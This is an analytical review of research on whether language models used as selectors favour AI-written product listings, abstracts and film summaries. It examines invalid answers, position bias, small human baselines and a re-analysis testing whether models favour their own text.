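In the last of the three experiments, language models chose which of two films to recommend for purchase, based only on a plot summary of each. Both summaries actually described the same film. One came from Wikipedia, and a model wrote the other given only the film's title and year. The same five models from 2023 and 2024 again wrote the summaries and made the choices. Laurito and colleagues found that, on average, the models picked the film with GPT-4's summary in 70% of valid trials and the film with GPT-3.5's summary in 56%.

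These figures are harder to interpret than those for products and papers. The two summaries of a film can differ greatly in content, and one of the shares behind the 70% changed a lot when the researchers repeated the test.

### Writing from memory

The 250 films are a random sample from the collection behind *Learning latent personas of film characters* (Bamman, O'Connor and Smith, 2013). No modern language model could have helped write the Wikipedia text, since it dates from 2013 or earlier.

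Each generator was given a list of features in the product experiment and the full paper in the paper experiment, but for the films it had to rely on its training data for the plot. Laurito and colleagues supplied the full paper because, they explain, an abstract is hard to write from a title alone.

How well this works depends on the film. Language models are usually trained on Wikipedia, so the generator may have learned a famous film's plot from the same article its summary is compared with. The two summaries could then be very similar, even in wording. For an obscure film, the generator may have learned little of the plot and may fill the gaps with plausible events. If it makes up enough of the story, the selector is in effect comparing two different films. A selector that recommends the one with the better story is then following the prompt, regardless of who wrote the summary.

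Newer models also make such mistakes. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 supplied descriptions, casts and other details of films and series from its training data alone. According to the headline, the model completely hallucinated one title in five. The test comes from Gracenote, whose entertainment database served as the alternative source, so the company had an interest in a poor score. Because the test included series and used a different model, the figure can't be applied to GPT-4's summaries of films from before 2013. But it does suggest that giving a model a film's title is a weak substitute for giving it a list of facts.

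The summaries probably also differ in how they handle the ending. Wikipedia's plot summaries normally include it. A generated summary may stop earlier, as the text on a DVD case does, or stay vague because the model lacks the details. Most people deciding whether to buy a film would rather not know the ending, so an assistant that favors the vaguer summary may be serving its client well. An assistant that favors a full account would lean toward Wikipedia's. The article gives no figures for how often the summaries contained errors or gave away the ending.

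Wikipedia is also an odd source for a sales text. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers write it, but defend the choice by arguing that many other sites display its text, so an assistant could plausibly encounter it. But encyclopedia editors have no reason to sell the film, so a distributor's blurb would probably compete better against an AI-written summary.

### Does only authorship vary?

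In their discussion, Laurito and colleagues describe the texts in their experiments as "content-equivalent promotional texts". Yu points out that the design has to assume the texts are equivalent in substance. This is a reasonable assumption for the products, since both listings are based on the same set of features, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the film summaries have equivalent content. A preference for GPT-4's summaries could therefore come from what they leave out or make up, as well as from their style.

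The comparison with people partly controls for differences between the stories the summaries tell. Human judges saw pairs from the same set and chose GPT-4's summaries 58% of the time and GPT-3.5's 57% of the time. If GPT-4's version simply told a more attractive story, people should have noticed too. The control is only partial because a model may have learned a film's plot in training, while a research assistant has probably never seen most of the 250 films. The model could then detect an invented plot that a person would accept, or favor the Wikipedia text because it is familiar. Both effects would make the models choose AI-written summaries less often, so the looser matching doesn't necessarily exaggerate their preference for AI-written text.

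The film experiment could be improved by using the product experiment's design. A model could extract the main plot points from each Wikipedia summary, and the generators could write from that list. Asking the generators to include the ending only when the human summary does would remove another difference between the AI and human texts.

The existing result indicates that a shop could win more recommendations from these five models by replacing its Wikipedia text with GPT-4's version, even without giving GPT-4 any information about the film. It is weaker evidence that the models respond to AI style itself.

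### Results by generator

Across all 25 combinations of generator and selector, the selectors chose the AI-written summary about 63% of the time, a figure calculated from the averages in Żatuchin's re-analysis. That is well below the 78% for product listings and slightly above the 61% for abstracts.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had a smaller advantage for film plot summaries than in either of the other domains. But the three open-weight generators (Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) together averaged about 63%, seven points more than for abstracts. This may be because they had trouble working from a long scientific paper, whereas for plot summaries they were given only a title.

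Pape (2025), in *New study*, reports that Mixtral and GPT-4 did best as generators of film summaries. This is a weak source, a short news item in a retailer's online magazine that wrongly credits the research to Stanford. However, the product results it reports, with GPT-4 and Qwen ahead, agree with the estimate from Żatuchin's averages. If Pape is also right about the films, Mixtral was one of the best generators of plot summaries but one of the weakest generators of product listings, so a generator's success would depend heavily on the kind of text.

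In Żatuchin's figures, the best and worst generators' averages are at least 18 share points apart in each domain. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are only 14 points apart on films, so at least one of the other three generators must have done better than GPT-4 or worse than GPT-3.5.

The evidence of a preference is much stronger for GPT-4's summaries than for GPT-3.5's. If we count each of the 250 films only once, the 0.70 for GPT-4 is more than six standard errors from an even split, while the 0.56 for GPT-3.5 is slightly less than two. Laurito and colleagues report a combined *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁶ for the film experiment, but their calculation excludes invalid answers, of which there were many.

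### Three runs of one test

Żatuchin's counts imply 870 invalid answers in the film experiment, about two thirds of the total for all three experiments. GPT-3.5 gave at least 570 of them when it was the selector.

The paper's repository contains several runs of some cells. Żatuchin found three runs of the cell in which GPT-3.5 chooses between GPT-4's summaries and Wikipedia's, all with the same prompts and 500 trials each. One run had 22 invalid answers and an AI-choice share of 0.54, another had 94 invalid answers and a share of 0.66, and the published run had 142 invalid answers and a share of 0.70.

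This is the largest difference between runs that Żatuchin found in any cell, and most cells barely changed. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since 0.54 and 0.70 are nearly five standard errors apart if we treat the trials as independent. A reader who saw only the run with 22 invalid answers would conclude that GPT-3.5 hardly favored GPT-4's summaries.

### How invalid answers can move a share

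Suppose that if a selector always answered clearly, it would choose the AI-written summary in 270 of 500 trials, a share of 0.54, and the Wikipedia summary in the other 230. Now suppose 120 of its answers are unclear and the researchers drop them.

The same selector preferences can produce different shares, depending on which trials make up the 120. If the 120 are a random sample of the trials, the share stays at about 0.54. If the selector would have chosen Wikipedia's summary in all of them, the share rises to 270 / (270 + 110) = 0.71. If it would have chosen the AI-written summary in all of them, the share falls to 150 / (150 + 230) = 0.39.

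For each of the three runs, the lowest possible share for GPT-4's summaries counts every invalid answer as a choice of Wikipedia's summary, and the highest counts every one as a choice of GPT-4's. The counts of choices in the table are approximate because they come from rounded shares.

| Invalid answers | GPT-4's summary chosen | Wikipedia's summary chosen | Share of valid answers | Possible share of all 500 trials |
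|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 258 | 220 | 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| 94 | 268 | 138 | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| 142 (published) | 251 | 107 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.79 |

GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's summary about equally often in all three runs, while its choices of Wikipedia's summary fell by half. Its underlying preference may not have changed, and answers that would have gone to Wikipedia may have become unclear instead. A share of about 0.55 would fit all three runs. But this would require more than four fifths of the invalid answers in the published run to be lost choices of Wikipedia's summary, and the counts don't show that they were.

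It isn't obvious why one kind of choice would be unclear more often, but it is easy to give an unclear answer about films. If a selector recommends a film by its title without giving the number of the summary, readers can't tell which summary it chose, because both are about that film.

### A mismatch in the published figures

Position bias may explain the jump better. The evidence starts with a discrepancy in the PNAS article. Its table of order effects lists 22 invalid answers for GPT-3.5 on films, but the published share comes from the run with 142. The table appears to describe a different run from the figure that shows the shares, since the counts are hard to explain otherwise.

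The row may even combine two runs. It lists 22 invalid answers, which leaves 478 valid ones, and a first-option rate of 49.26%. No whole number of choices out of 478 gives that rate, since 235 gives 49.16% and 236 gives 49.37%. But 200 out of 406 does, and 406 is the number of valid answers in the run with 94 invalid ones.

Żatuchin reports that two same-day runs of this cell had first-option rates of 0.49 and 0.11. If the 0.49 belongs to the run with 94 invalid answers, the 0.11 probably belongs to the run with 22. In that run, GPT-3.5 would have chosen the second summary about nine times out of ten, whatever it contained. As with Llama's product choices, this position bias would cap the AI-choice share, here at about 0.61. The 0.54 would then reflect a strong position bias rather than a weak preference, and 0.66 would be the better estimate. The remaining difference between 0.66 and 0.70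 is small enough to be due to chance.

The two explanations lead to opposite corrections. If the answers lost from GPT-3.5 were mainly choices of Wikipedia's summary, the published 0.70 is too high. If GPT-3.5 resorted to choosing by position in the run with 22 invalid answers, the 0.54 is too low. The change in how often it chose the first option supports the second explanation more, but which rate belongs to which run is inferred. The second explanation also doesn't explain why the tendency to choose by position changed so much within a day.

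The published run, with 28% invalid answers, is just within the limit that Laurito and colleagues tolerated. They write that they reduced the effect of such answers by using more texts and comparisons. More comparisons reduce random error, but they don't help if a selector gives unclear answers more often on one kind of pair, because those pairs will still be underrepresented among the valid answers. Repeating the query until the selector made a clear choice would at least have produced a choice for every pair.

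The average for GPT-4's summaries is fairly robust to these problems. Replacing 0.70 with 0.54 for this one selector lowers the average over all five from 70% to about 67%. Counting every invalid answer from all five selectors as a choice of Wikipedia's summary still leaves the average above 60%, assuming that the table of order effects gives the right counts for the other four. The average for GPT-3.5's summaries is 56%, which is much closer to 50%. Counting only GPT-3.5's own invalid answers as choices of Wikipedia's summary would lower it to about 53%, if GPT-3.5's share in that cell was close to the average.

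## People choosing on the same pairs

Models chose the film with GPT-3.5's summary 56% of the time, and people chose it 57% of the time. For every other kind of text that people judged, models chose the AI-written version more often than people did. Laurito and colleagues count only this excess as AI–AI bias, so their conclusion depends as much on the human choices as on the models'.

### The human test

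The researchers hired 13 research assistants of varied backgrounds through an online job board. Six of them judged each of the three kinds of item, so some must have judged more than one kind. Each assistant saw a random set of matched pairs without knowing which text was AI-written. All the AI-written texts they saw came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so there is no human baseline for texts written by Llama 3.1, Mixtral or Qwen2.5.

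The research assistants could answer that they had no preference, but the prompts required the models to choose. The question may also have been different. According to the PNAS article, the assistants chose the item they preferred, which is close to the models' task. According to the preprint, they chose the description they preferred, and someone can like a description without wanting to buy the product. Laurito and colleagues call the test preliminary and point out that research assistants are not actual users.

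### The six gaps

The table gives the published percentages of choices that went to the AI-written description. The models' figures are averages over the five selectors from 2023 and 2024, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Generator | Item | People | Models | Human–model gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36 | 89 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61 | 78 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58 | 70 | 12 |
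| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29 | 66 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49 | 60 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57 | 56 | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues describe the gap as moderate on average. The six gaps average about 21 points, but that figure represents none of the three domains well. The two product gaps average 45 points and the other four about 10. Every selector chose the AI-written listings more often than people did, by 26 to 59 points in Żatuchin's count.

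People preferred the human-written product listings, while the models preferred the AI-written ones. The gap between them is therefore the models' distance above 50% plus people's distance below it. For GPT-4's listings, the models were 39 points above and people were 14 below. For GPT-3.5's, the models were 16 points above and people were 21 below, so people's preference for the human-written listings accounts for more than half of that gap. Like the models, people leaned toward the AI-written text for GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, which the researchers had not expected.

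The article's summary chart is less suitable for comparing people with models, because its human bars average over two generators, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while its model bars average over all five. For papers, the chart shows an average of 55% for people and about 61% for models, a difference of six points. The difference is 14 points when both averages use only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Counting "no preference"

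The preprint, which covers products and papers, gives the human assistants' raw answers. In it, Laurito and colleagues divided the number of times people chose AI-written text by all their answers, including "no preference". For the models, they left out invalid answers and divided by clear choices only. With GPT-4's abstracts, people chose the AI-written text 167 times and the human-written text 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. People therefore chose the AI-written text in 167/279 = 0.60 of all answers, or 167/255 = 0.65 of clear choices.

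Neither method matches the models' situation exactly. A model with no preference still has to choose, and it picks the AI-written text about half the time. The closest human equivalent is to split people's "no preference" answers evenly between the two texts.

| AI-written text | Chose AI | Chose human | No preference | Share, "no preference" included | Share, left out | Share, split evenly | Published share |
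|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's listings | 59 | 138 | 17 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5's listings | 94 | 185 | 42 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4's abstracts | 167 | 88 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5's abstracts | 114 | 100 | 35 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Counting "no preference" answers lowers the share of people's choices that went to the AI-written text by two to eight points, and widens the gap between people and models by the same amount. The effect matters little for products but accounts for a good part of the gap for papers. Measured against the models' final shares, leaving out "no preference" shrinks the gap from 18 to about 13 points for GPT-4's abstracts, and from 14 to about seven for GPT-3.5's. People chose GPT-3.5's abstracts over the human-written ones 114 times to 100, but counting "no preference" puts the share at 0.46, which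 looks like a slight preference for the human-written abstracts.

No single rule turns these counts into the published shares. The 29% for GPT-3.5's listings fits the preprint's method, the two figures for abstracts fall between the methods' results, and the 36% for GPT-4's listings is higher than all three methods give. Counting every "no preference" answer as a vote for the AI-written text would produce the 36%, but the same rule gives 42% for GPT-3.5's listings. The researchers probably added or replaced judgments between the two versions. The PNAS tables list percentages without counts, so they don't show how "no preference" answers were counted in the final shares.

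Whether the published shares include "no preference" answers would matter most for the films. In the preprint, between 8% and 14% of the answers were "no preference". If the published film shares include, say, 10% of such answers, leaving them out would raise the share of people's choices that went to GPT-4's summaries from 58% to 64% and halve the gap between people and the models to six points. People would then have chosen GPT-3.5's summaries seven points more often than the models did.

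By all three methods, the raw counts show that people liked GPT-4's listings slightly less than GPT-3.5's, although the published shares put GPT-4's seven points ahead. The models preferred GPT-4's by 23 points, so whatever makes those listings so much more attractive to models apparently had little effect on these six people.

### Six judges, hundreds of judgments

With 214 judgments of GPT-4's listings, the sampling error would be about three percentage points if the judgments were independent. But six people made them, about 36 each. Someone who dislikes advertising language will reject most of the AI-written listings, so their later rejections add hardly any information about people in general.

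If the six human assistants' individual AI-choice shares have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their average is 0.15/√6, or about 0.06. With only six people, the usual 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.16. For GPT-4's abstracts, the interval around the human share of 0.61 would run from 0.45 to 0.77, just below the models' share of 0.78.

The same formula gives the standard deviation between assistants at which each gap would fall within this interval. For GPT-4's listings it is about 0.50, roughly what would result if each assistant always picked one kind of text. For GPT-3.5's listings it is 0.35, which is also very large. But it is only 0.16 for GPT-4's abstracts, and about 0.11 for GPT-3.5's abstracts and GPT-4's film summaries. If each person judges about 40 pairs, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.08, so modest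 differences in taste would be enough to reach 0.11.

Among the 20 language-processing researchers who compared passages for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, some clearly found the human versions more trustworthy and authentic, while others strongly preferred the versions a model had revised. Żatuchin describes a similar problem among models, where the shares for individual combinations of generator and selector have about four times the variance that independent trials would produce.

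More judgments from the same six people would therefore help much less than more people. If individual tastes really vary by 0.15, 400 judgments give a standard error of about 0.035 when spread over 40 people, compared with about 0.066 when they come from six.

### The argument from gap to bias

Laurito and colleagues treat how often people chose the AI-written description as an upper limit on how much of a model's preference real quality signals in the text can explain, because any such signal should influence people as well. They attribute any preference beyond this limit to either a mistaken conclusion drawn from style or a liking for AI prose unrelated to the task. They consider both to be defects, but acknowledge that further evidence could refute their argument.

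The comparison also accounts for the possibility that AI prose appeals to everyone, an effect the researchers call "AI charisma". Subtracting the human share leaves the part of the preference that is specific to models.

The upper limit is the most doubtful step because it assumes that people notice valid signals as reliably as models do. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the more informative abstract for 80% of the papers. A careful reader who spots the better abstract 95% of the time chooses GPT-4's in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of pairs. A reader who spots it only 70% of the time chooses GPT-4's in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Neither reader is biased, yet these figures are almost the same as the actual shares of 78% for the models and 61% for people. Research assistants working through dozens of abstracts could plausibly read less carefully than a model does. The gap for GPT-4's film summaries could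 have the same explanation.

Careless reading can pull the share of people choosing the AI-written text toward 50% but not past it, which makes the product result much stronger evidence. People chose GPT-4's listings in 36% of cases and the models chose them in 89%, so the two groups disagree about which listing makes the better case for the product. The preprint's conclusion is more cautious for papers than for products, which fits the human data better than a general claim about all three domains.

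People could also be biased. If they mark down listings that sound like advertising, even when the product is fine, their share is too low to serve as an upper limit. Suppose valid signals alone would give GPT-4's listings 55%, and a dislike of sales talk lowered people's share to 36%. Then 34 of the 53 points would be the models' error and 19 would be the people's. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure which choices turned out well, for example by checking whether buyers were satisfied or whether the chosen papers were useful in the review.

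### Yu's letter and the reply

Yu calls the preference a possible case of "style-based overfitting" rather than a bias against a group. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same thing as a halo effect, in which the AI style makes the item itself look better. The human test shows that people and models respond differently to the same texts, but not which features they respond to, so it can't identify the cause. Both papers call for further work on this question.

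To rule out a difference in quality, Yu suggests adding human texts by experts or controlling for the quality of the prose. Kulveit and colleagues point to the expertise behind the existing listings and abstracts, but the human test is better evidence than the writers' credentials. If the sellers' listings had been noticeably worse than GPT-4's, people reading them blind should have preferred GPT-4's, but they chose the sellers' listings more than twice as often. For products, then, the evidence is against Yu. For abstracts and film summaries, people leaned toward GPT-4's versions, which fits Yu's more modest suggestion that quality explains *some* of the preference.

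Kulveit and colleagues say they ran the human test because models might, as Yu suggests, simply favor effective communication. They argue that "effective" has no grounding unless it means effective for human readers. Without that condition, the result could be described as AI systems communicating with AI agents more effectively than people can, but they consider that the risk they set out to study. The measurement behind this reply is less convincing than the argument, because it uses the opinions of six people per domain as the human standard.

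Yu's last question is whether developers should correct the bias or more people should get access to AI writing help. The reply doesn't address this. The PNAS article suggests a partial answer, because it treats the cost of such help as a harm in itself, even to those who can pay. Wider access would reduce that harm only if the help were cheap, and it wouldn't change the models' preference.

### Larger studies of readers

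Both sides agree that the human test should be larger and more varied. No published study seems to have repeated it on the same pairs, but several have asked more people to compare other kinds of human-written and AI-written text.

For abstracts, the best comparison is *LLM or Human?*. Its 69 readers knew machine learning, and most had or were working toward a doctorate. The researchers took 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write a new abstract for each from the full text, as well as a separate edited version of the original abstract. Each reader worked on three papers, rating one version closely before seeing all three and choosing a favorite. Half of the readers knew which version was which.

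Overall, readers chose the edited abstract 45% of the time, and the original and the fully AI-written one about 27% or 28% each. Readers who knew how each version had been produced accounted for this preference, choosing the edited one 55% of the time. Blind readers showed no significant preference among the three. In their tests, the researchers treated each reader, rather than each choice, as one observation, which avoids the problem with the six assistants.

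If we set the edited version aside, people in this study chose the AI-written abstract about as often as the human one. The assistants chose GPT-3.5's abstracts at a similar rate, 49% of the time. They chose GPT-4's more often, at 61%, but GPT-4 is a much stronger writer than an eight-billion-parameter model. These results make the human baseline for abstracts look plausible but still imprecise.

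*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* tested only AI revision of existing paragraphs. Twenty researchers compared 200 paragraphs, mostly from introductions, with versions revised by GPT-3.5, and two people judged each pair. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favored the revised version by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. For authenticity the difference was 0.12, and for trustworthiness it was 0.08, too small to be statistically reliable. In interviews afterwards, five participants were mostly negative about AI writing, although the ratings as a whole favored it.

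The design favors large differences, because the researchers picked their pairs from those the revision had changed most, and many of the prompts asked for clearer writing. The model also reworded human content, whereas Laurito and colleagues had models write the whole text. Still, the results suggest that people find GPT-3.5's style clearer but don't trust the content much more. Such readers have no strong reason to choose the paper with the AI-written abstract.

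*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests whether people can recognise AI-written text, using 16 datasets in nine languages. In a smaller test of preferences, ten annotators, all language-processing researchers, judged texts in Chinese, Russian and Arabic, including answers to questions, student essays, news, summaries and tweets. For each item, they could choose a human text, a machine text from an ordinary prompt, a machine text from a prompt designed to make it more human-like, or none of these.

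The annotators chose among three texts, two of them machine-written, so random choices would pick machine text two thirds of the time. They chose the human text about half the time. On the datasets where they had trouble telling human from machine text, they chose machine text in at least two thirds of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people favor human text when they recognise it and otherwise tend to favor machine text. The results support the first conclusion better than the second, because half is above the one third expected by chance for human text, while random choices would also produce a two-thirds share for machine text.

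### Would more people reject the AI-written listings?

Wang and colleagues' annotators correctly identified the human text or its machine counterpart 87.6% of the time on average, and did better when they could compare two texts than when they saw only one. The human assistants in Laurito and colleagues' product experiment also saw pairs. They weren't told which listing came from a model, but some may have guessed it from the style and marked that listing down. In that case, the comparison between models and people would include a human bias against AI text.

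There are reasons to doubt that this explains the low share. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study were experts in language models, whereas the blind readers in *LLM or Human?* were poor at recognizing AI text, with only three of their 33 guesses about fully AI-written abstracts correct. A general prejudice against AI text should also have lowered the assistants' shares for abstracts and films. Yet their shares were well above half for both sets of film summaries, and at or above half in five of the six ways to count GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's abstracts from the raw data. The AI-written listings may instead have sounded too much like advertising, since the researchers found them overstated compared with the sellers' own.

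However, people rated AI-generated advertisements higher in quality than human ones in a study by Zhang and Gosline, which *LLM or Human?* summarises. Telling them about the AI's role reduced the advantage. Rating an advertisement is different from choosing a product, and professional advertisements differ from marketplace listings. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that people in general would choose an AI-written listing only a third of the time.

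With a standard deviation of 0.15 among judges, the interval around the published 36% for GPT-4's listings runs from about 20% to 52%. A larger panel could therefore find that people have no preference, which would reduce the gap between models and people from 53 points to 39. Even if people chose GPT-4's listings 60% of the time, the gap would still be 29 points. For GPT-3.5's listings, the gap would fall from 37 points to 16 if people had no preference, and to six if they chose the AI-written listings 60% of the time.

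If people chose the AI-written product descriptions more than half the time, the product result would also no longer stand apart from the others, because people and models would lean the same way. The difference between them could then partly reflect how carefully each group reads. A new panel would need several dozen ordinary shoppers, each judging a few pairs. They would need to answer the same question as the models, with "no preference" offered to both groups or to neither.

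## Do models favour their own text? A re-analysis of the three experiments

The models chose AI-written text more often than people did, but GPT-4, for example, might choose GPT-4's listings because it favors AI text in general or because it favors its own. The difference matters to sellers because a listing written with one model would work for every assistant if they all favored the same text, but would do worse with assistants built on other models if each favored its own model's text.

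Żatuchin searched the data of Laurito and colleagues for an *own-model premium*, the extra share a selector gives its own model's text beyond what it gives AI-written text in general. Żatuchin found no premium large enough to detect. The result applies only to the five models in the data, all from 2023 and 2024.

Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in whether models share the same preferences, which the paper discloses. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Anyone can check the figures against the public counts.

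### Separating the premium from everything else

For each kind of item, the shares form a table with five rows for the generators and five columns for the selectors. In the five diagonal cells, a selector judges its own model's text.

A high share on the diagonal proves little. GPT-4 often chose its own listings, but so did every other selector. Żatuchin therefore splits each share into parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

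Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the AI-choice share when selector *j* judges text by generator *i*, and μ is the overall level. The term *a*ᵢ measures how well generator *i*'s text does with all selectors, and *b*ⱼ measures how much selector *j* favours AI-written text regardless of which model generated it. The bracket equals 1 when generator and selector are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the premium for a model's own text. The term *e*ᵢⱼ is the residual.

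In a hypothetical example with three models, A's text wins 80% of trials with an average selector, B's 65% and C's 60%. As a selector, A picks AI-written text five percentage points more often than average, and C five points less often. Each model also has a six-point bias toward its own text.

| Text written by | A chooses | B chooses | C chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
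| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Models A and C have the same premium, although A seems strongly biased toward itself and C chooses A's text more often than its own. The diagonal cells average 0.743 and the other six average 0.683, a difference equal to the 0.06 premium used to build the table. Subtracting the averages recovers the premium because each generator and each selector appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, so differences in writing strength and general leaning cancel out. They also cancel in a table of five models, so Żatuchin's estimate of γ is the diagonal average minus the average of the other 20 cells.

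### Relabelling the selectors

Real shares also vary for reasons unrelated to authorship. To find out how large a premium such variation can produce, Żatuchin matched the five selectors with the five generators in all 120 possible ways, including the true one, and calculated the premium each time as if each matched pair were the same model. If authorship makes no difference, the true matching should not stand out. The *p*-value is the fraction of the 120 matchings, including the true one, with a premium at least as large as that of the true matching.

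In the invented example, the true matching gives 0.06 and the others give 0 or −0.03. There are only six matchings, so the *p*-value is still 1/6, the lowest possible. With five models, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

| Experiment | Own model's text | Other models' text | Own-model premium | 95% interval | Matchings at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 29 of 120 |
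| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 89 of 120 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 8 of 120 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 17 of 120 |

The pooled premium is about two share points, with a *p*-value of 0.14. In four of the 15 rows, the generator's own model chose the generator's text more often than any other selector did, compared with the three rows expected by chance.

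The evidence against a premium is stronger for products and papers than for films. The film estimate is above five points, only eight matchings reach it, and its interval extends to 12. Żatuchin got almost the same estimate from other runs of the same cells, so it doesn't depend on which runs went into the table.

It would not be surprising if models did favour their own summaries of films. The generators wrote the plot summaries from memory, so a summary by the selector's own model may match the plot as the selector recalls it, and the selector could favour that version for its content. The data can't show whether this happened.

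### Two models from one company

Selectors might also favour text from a related model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only two of the five models from the same company, so Żatuchin added a term for the two cells in each table where one of them judges the other's text. The term was slightly negative in every experiment (−0.012 for products, −0.016 for papers and −0.039 for films) and −0.022 overall (*p* = 0.72).

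OpenAI's models therefore showed no sign of favoring each other. But the test used only one pair of models, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ greatly in ability, and the design can't separate the effect of that difference from that of a shared developer.

### What the test could have missed

Żatuchin simulated tables with the same noise and a premium of known size to find out how small a premium the test could detect. The test detected a premium of five share points in 82% of simulated product tables, 88% of paper tables and 42% of film tables, and 97% of the time when it pooled all three. The smallest premium it would detect 80% of the time is 4.5 share points for products, 4.6 for papers, 8.5 for films and 3.4 for all three pooled.

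The pooled test would almost certainly have detected a premium of ten points, but would usually have missed one of two points. For comparison, the five models chose GPT-4's listings 41 to 59 points more often than people did. The pooled figure assumes the premium is the same for all three kinds of item. If it were six points for films and zero for the others, the average would be two points, and the pooled test would probably miss the premium for films.

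A larger study would gain more from extra models than from extra trials. For *k* models with *n* valid trials per cell, Żatuchin gives the standard error of the premium as

√[(σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*k* − 1)].

In this formula, *p* is a typical share, and σ is how much cells differ for reasons other than random choice, such as one selector's particular reaction to one generator's style. Running more trials reduces only the term with *n*, while adding models reduces the whole expression because each model adds a diagonal cell.

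With Żatuchin's values of 0.037 for σ and 0.7 for *p*, five models and 200 trials per cell give a standard error of about 0.025. Unlimited trials would lower it only to 0.018, whereas ten models with 200 trials per cell would lower it to 0.016. Five models need 3,000 trials per cell, or 75,000 in total, to detect a five-point premium 85% of the time. Eight models detect it slightly more often with 200 trials per cell, or 12,800 in total.

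### Why counting trials gives a false positive

Żatuchin also ran a more obvious analysis, a regression that treats each of the 21,828 valid trials as a separate observation, to show what goes wrong. It puts the film premium at 0.256 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.045, and the pooled estimate at 0.135, with a standard error of 0.034. Both appear highly significant.

Near the average film share, 0.256 in log-odds is about six percentage points, so the regression and the table show effects of about the same size. The regression's standard error is about one percentage point, while the one based on cells is about three.

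The 500 trials in a film cell all share whatever is peculiar to that cell, so they are not independent, and neither are the hundreds of judgments from six people in the human test. If random choice were the only source of noise, film cells would typically differ from the model's prediction by 0.022, but they actually differ by 0.063. The question is therefore whether the five diagonal cells stand out from 20 others that vary this much.

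The problem is worst for films, where cell shares have more than seven times the variance expected from random choice. For papers the ratio is 1.1, so those trials behave almost as if they were independent. The regression's pooled result mostly reflects the films, because they make up more than half of all trials. The matching test gives the three experiments equal weight.

### Order effects

For 27 runs, the repository also records how often the selector chose the text that came first. The rate ranges from 0.11 for GPT-3.5 on films to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 on products.

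Selectors saw each pair in both orders, so Żatuchin could separate items decided by content from items decided by order. Content decided the choice when a selector picked the same text both times, and order decided it when the selector picked the same position both times and therefore a different text. Order decided 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. Excluding the order-decided items changed a cell's AI-choice share by about 15 points on average and by 42 at most.

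Some of the items that Żatuchin attributes to order may instead reflect randomness in the model's choices. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. A selector that ignores order but picks its preferred text only with probability *p* each time will choose different texts when the order is swapped in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs. This is at most half, so a rate above 50% needs some effect of order. The median of 40% could come from a selector with no position bias that picks its preferred text 72% of the time. Order still mattered in 18 of the 27 runs, where the AI-written text won at a significantly different rate when it came first than when it came second.

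Position bias can make a selector seem to disfavour its own text. Llama 3.1 chose its own product listings in only 63% of trials, compared with 83% for the other four selectors. But the order of the listings decided 72% of items for Llama, compared with 26% for the others.

Each order-decided item counts as 0.5. The published figures imply that, among the items that content decided, Llama chose its own listing about 96% of the time and the other selectors chose it about 94% of the time. The measured shares are then

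Llama: 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.96 = 0.63

Other selectors: 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.74 × 0.94 = 0.83.

Nearly all of the 20-point difference comes from Llama's tendency to choose by position. On the items where the choice depended on content, Llama chose its own listings about two points more often than the other models did.

The distortion is in the opposite direction for Mixtral's listings. Mixtral seemed to favour its own text by 12 points, but the difference disappears when only content-decided items count. In the four rows of the tables where Żatuchin could make this comparison, the average premium is −0.026 with all items and −0.025 without the order-decided ones. Żatuchin concludes that order effects do not depend on whose text the selector is judging.

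Four rows are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the averages agree only after large errors in opposite directions cancel. Replacing Llama's and Mixtral's rows with their content-only values, and leaving the other three product rows unchanged, would raise the product premium from 0.013 to about 0.03, which is still less than the test could reliably detect.

### A table with a larger premium

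Żatuchin applied the same method to an experiment in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which did find a premium. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) answered factual questions using two short passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. In the part that Żatuchin used, only the Wikipedia passage led to the correct answer, but the models still usually followed the AI-written one. GPT-4 answered fewer than 18% of these questions correctly when the AI-written passages were its own.

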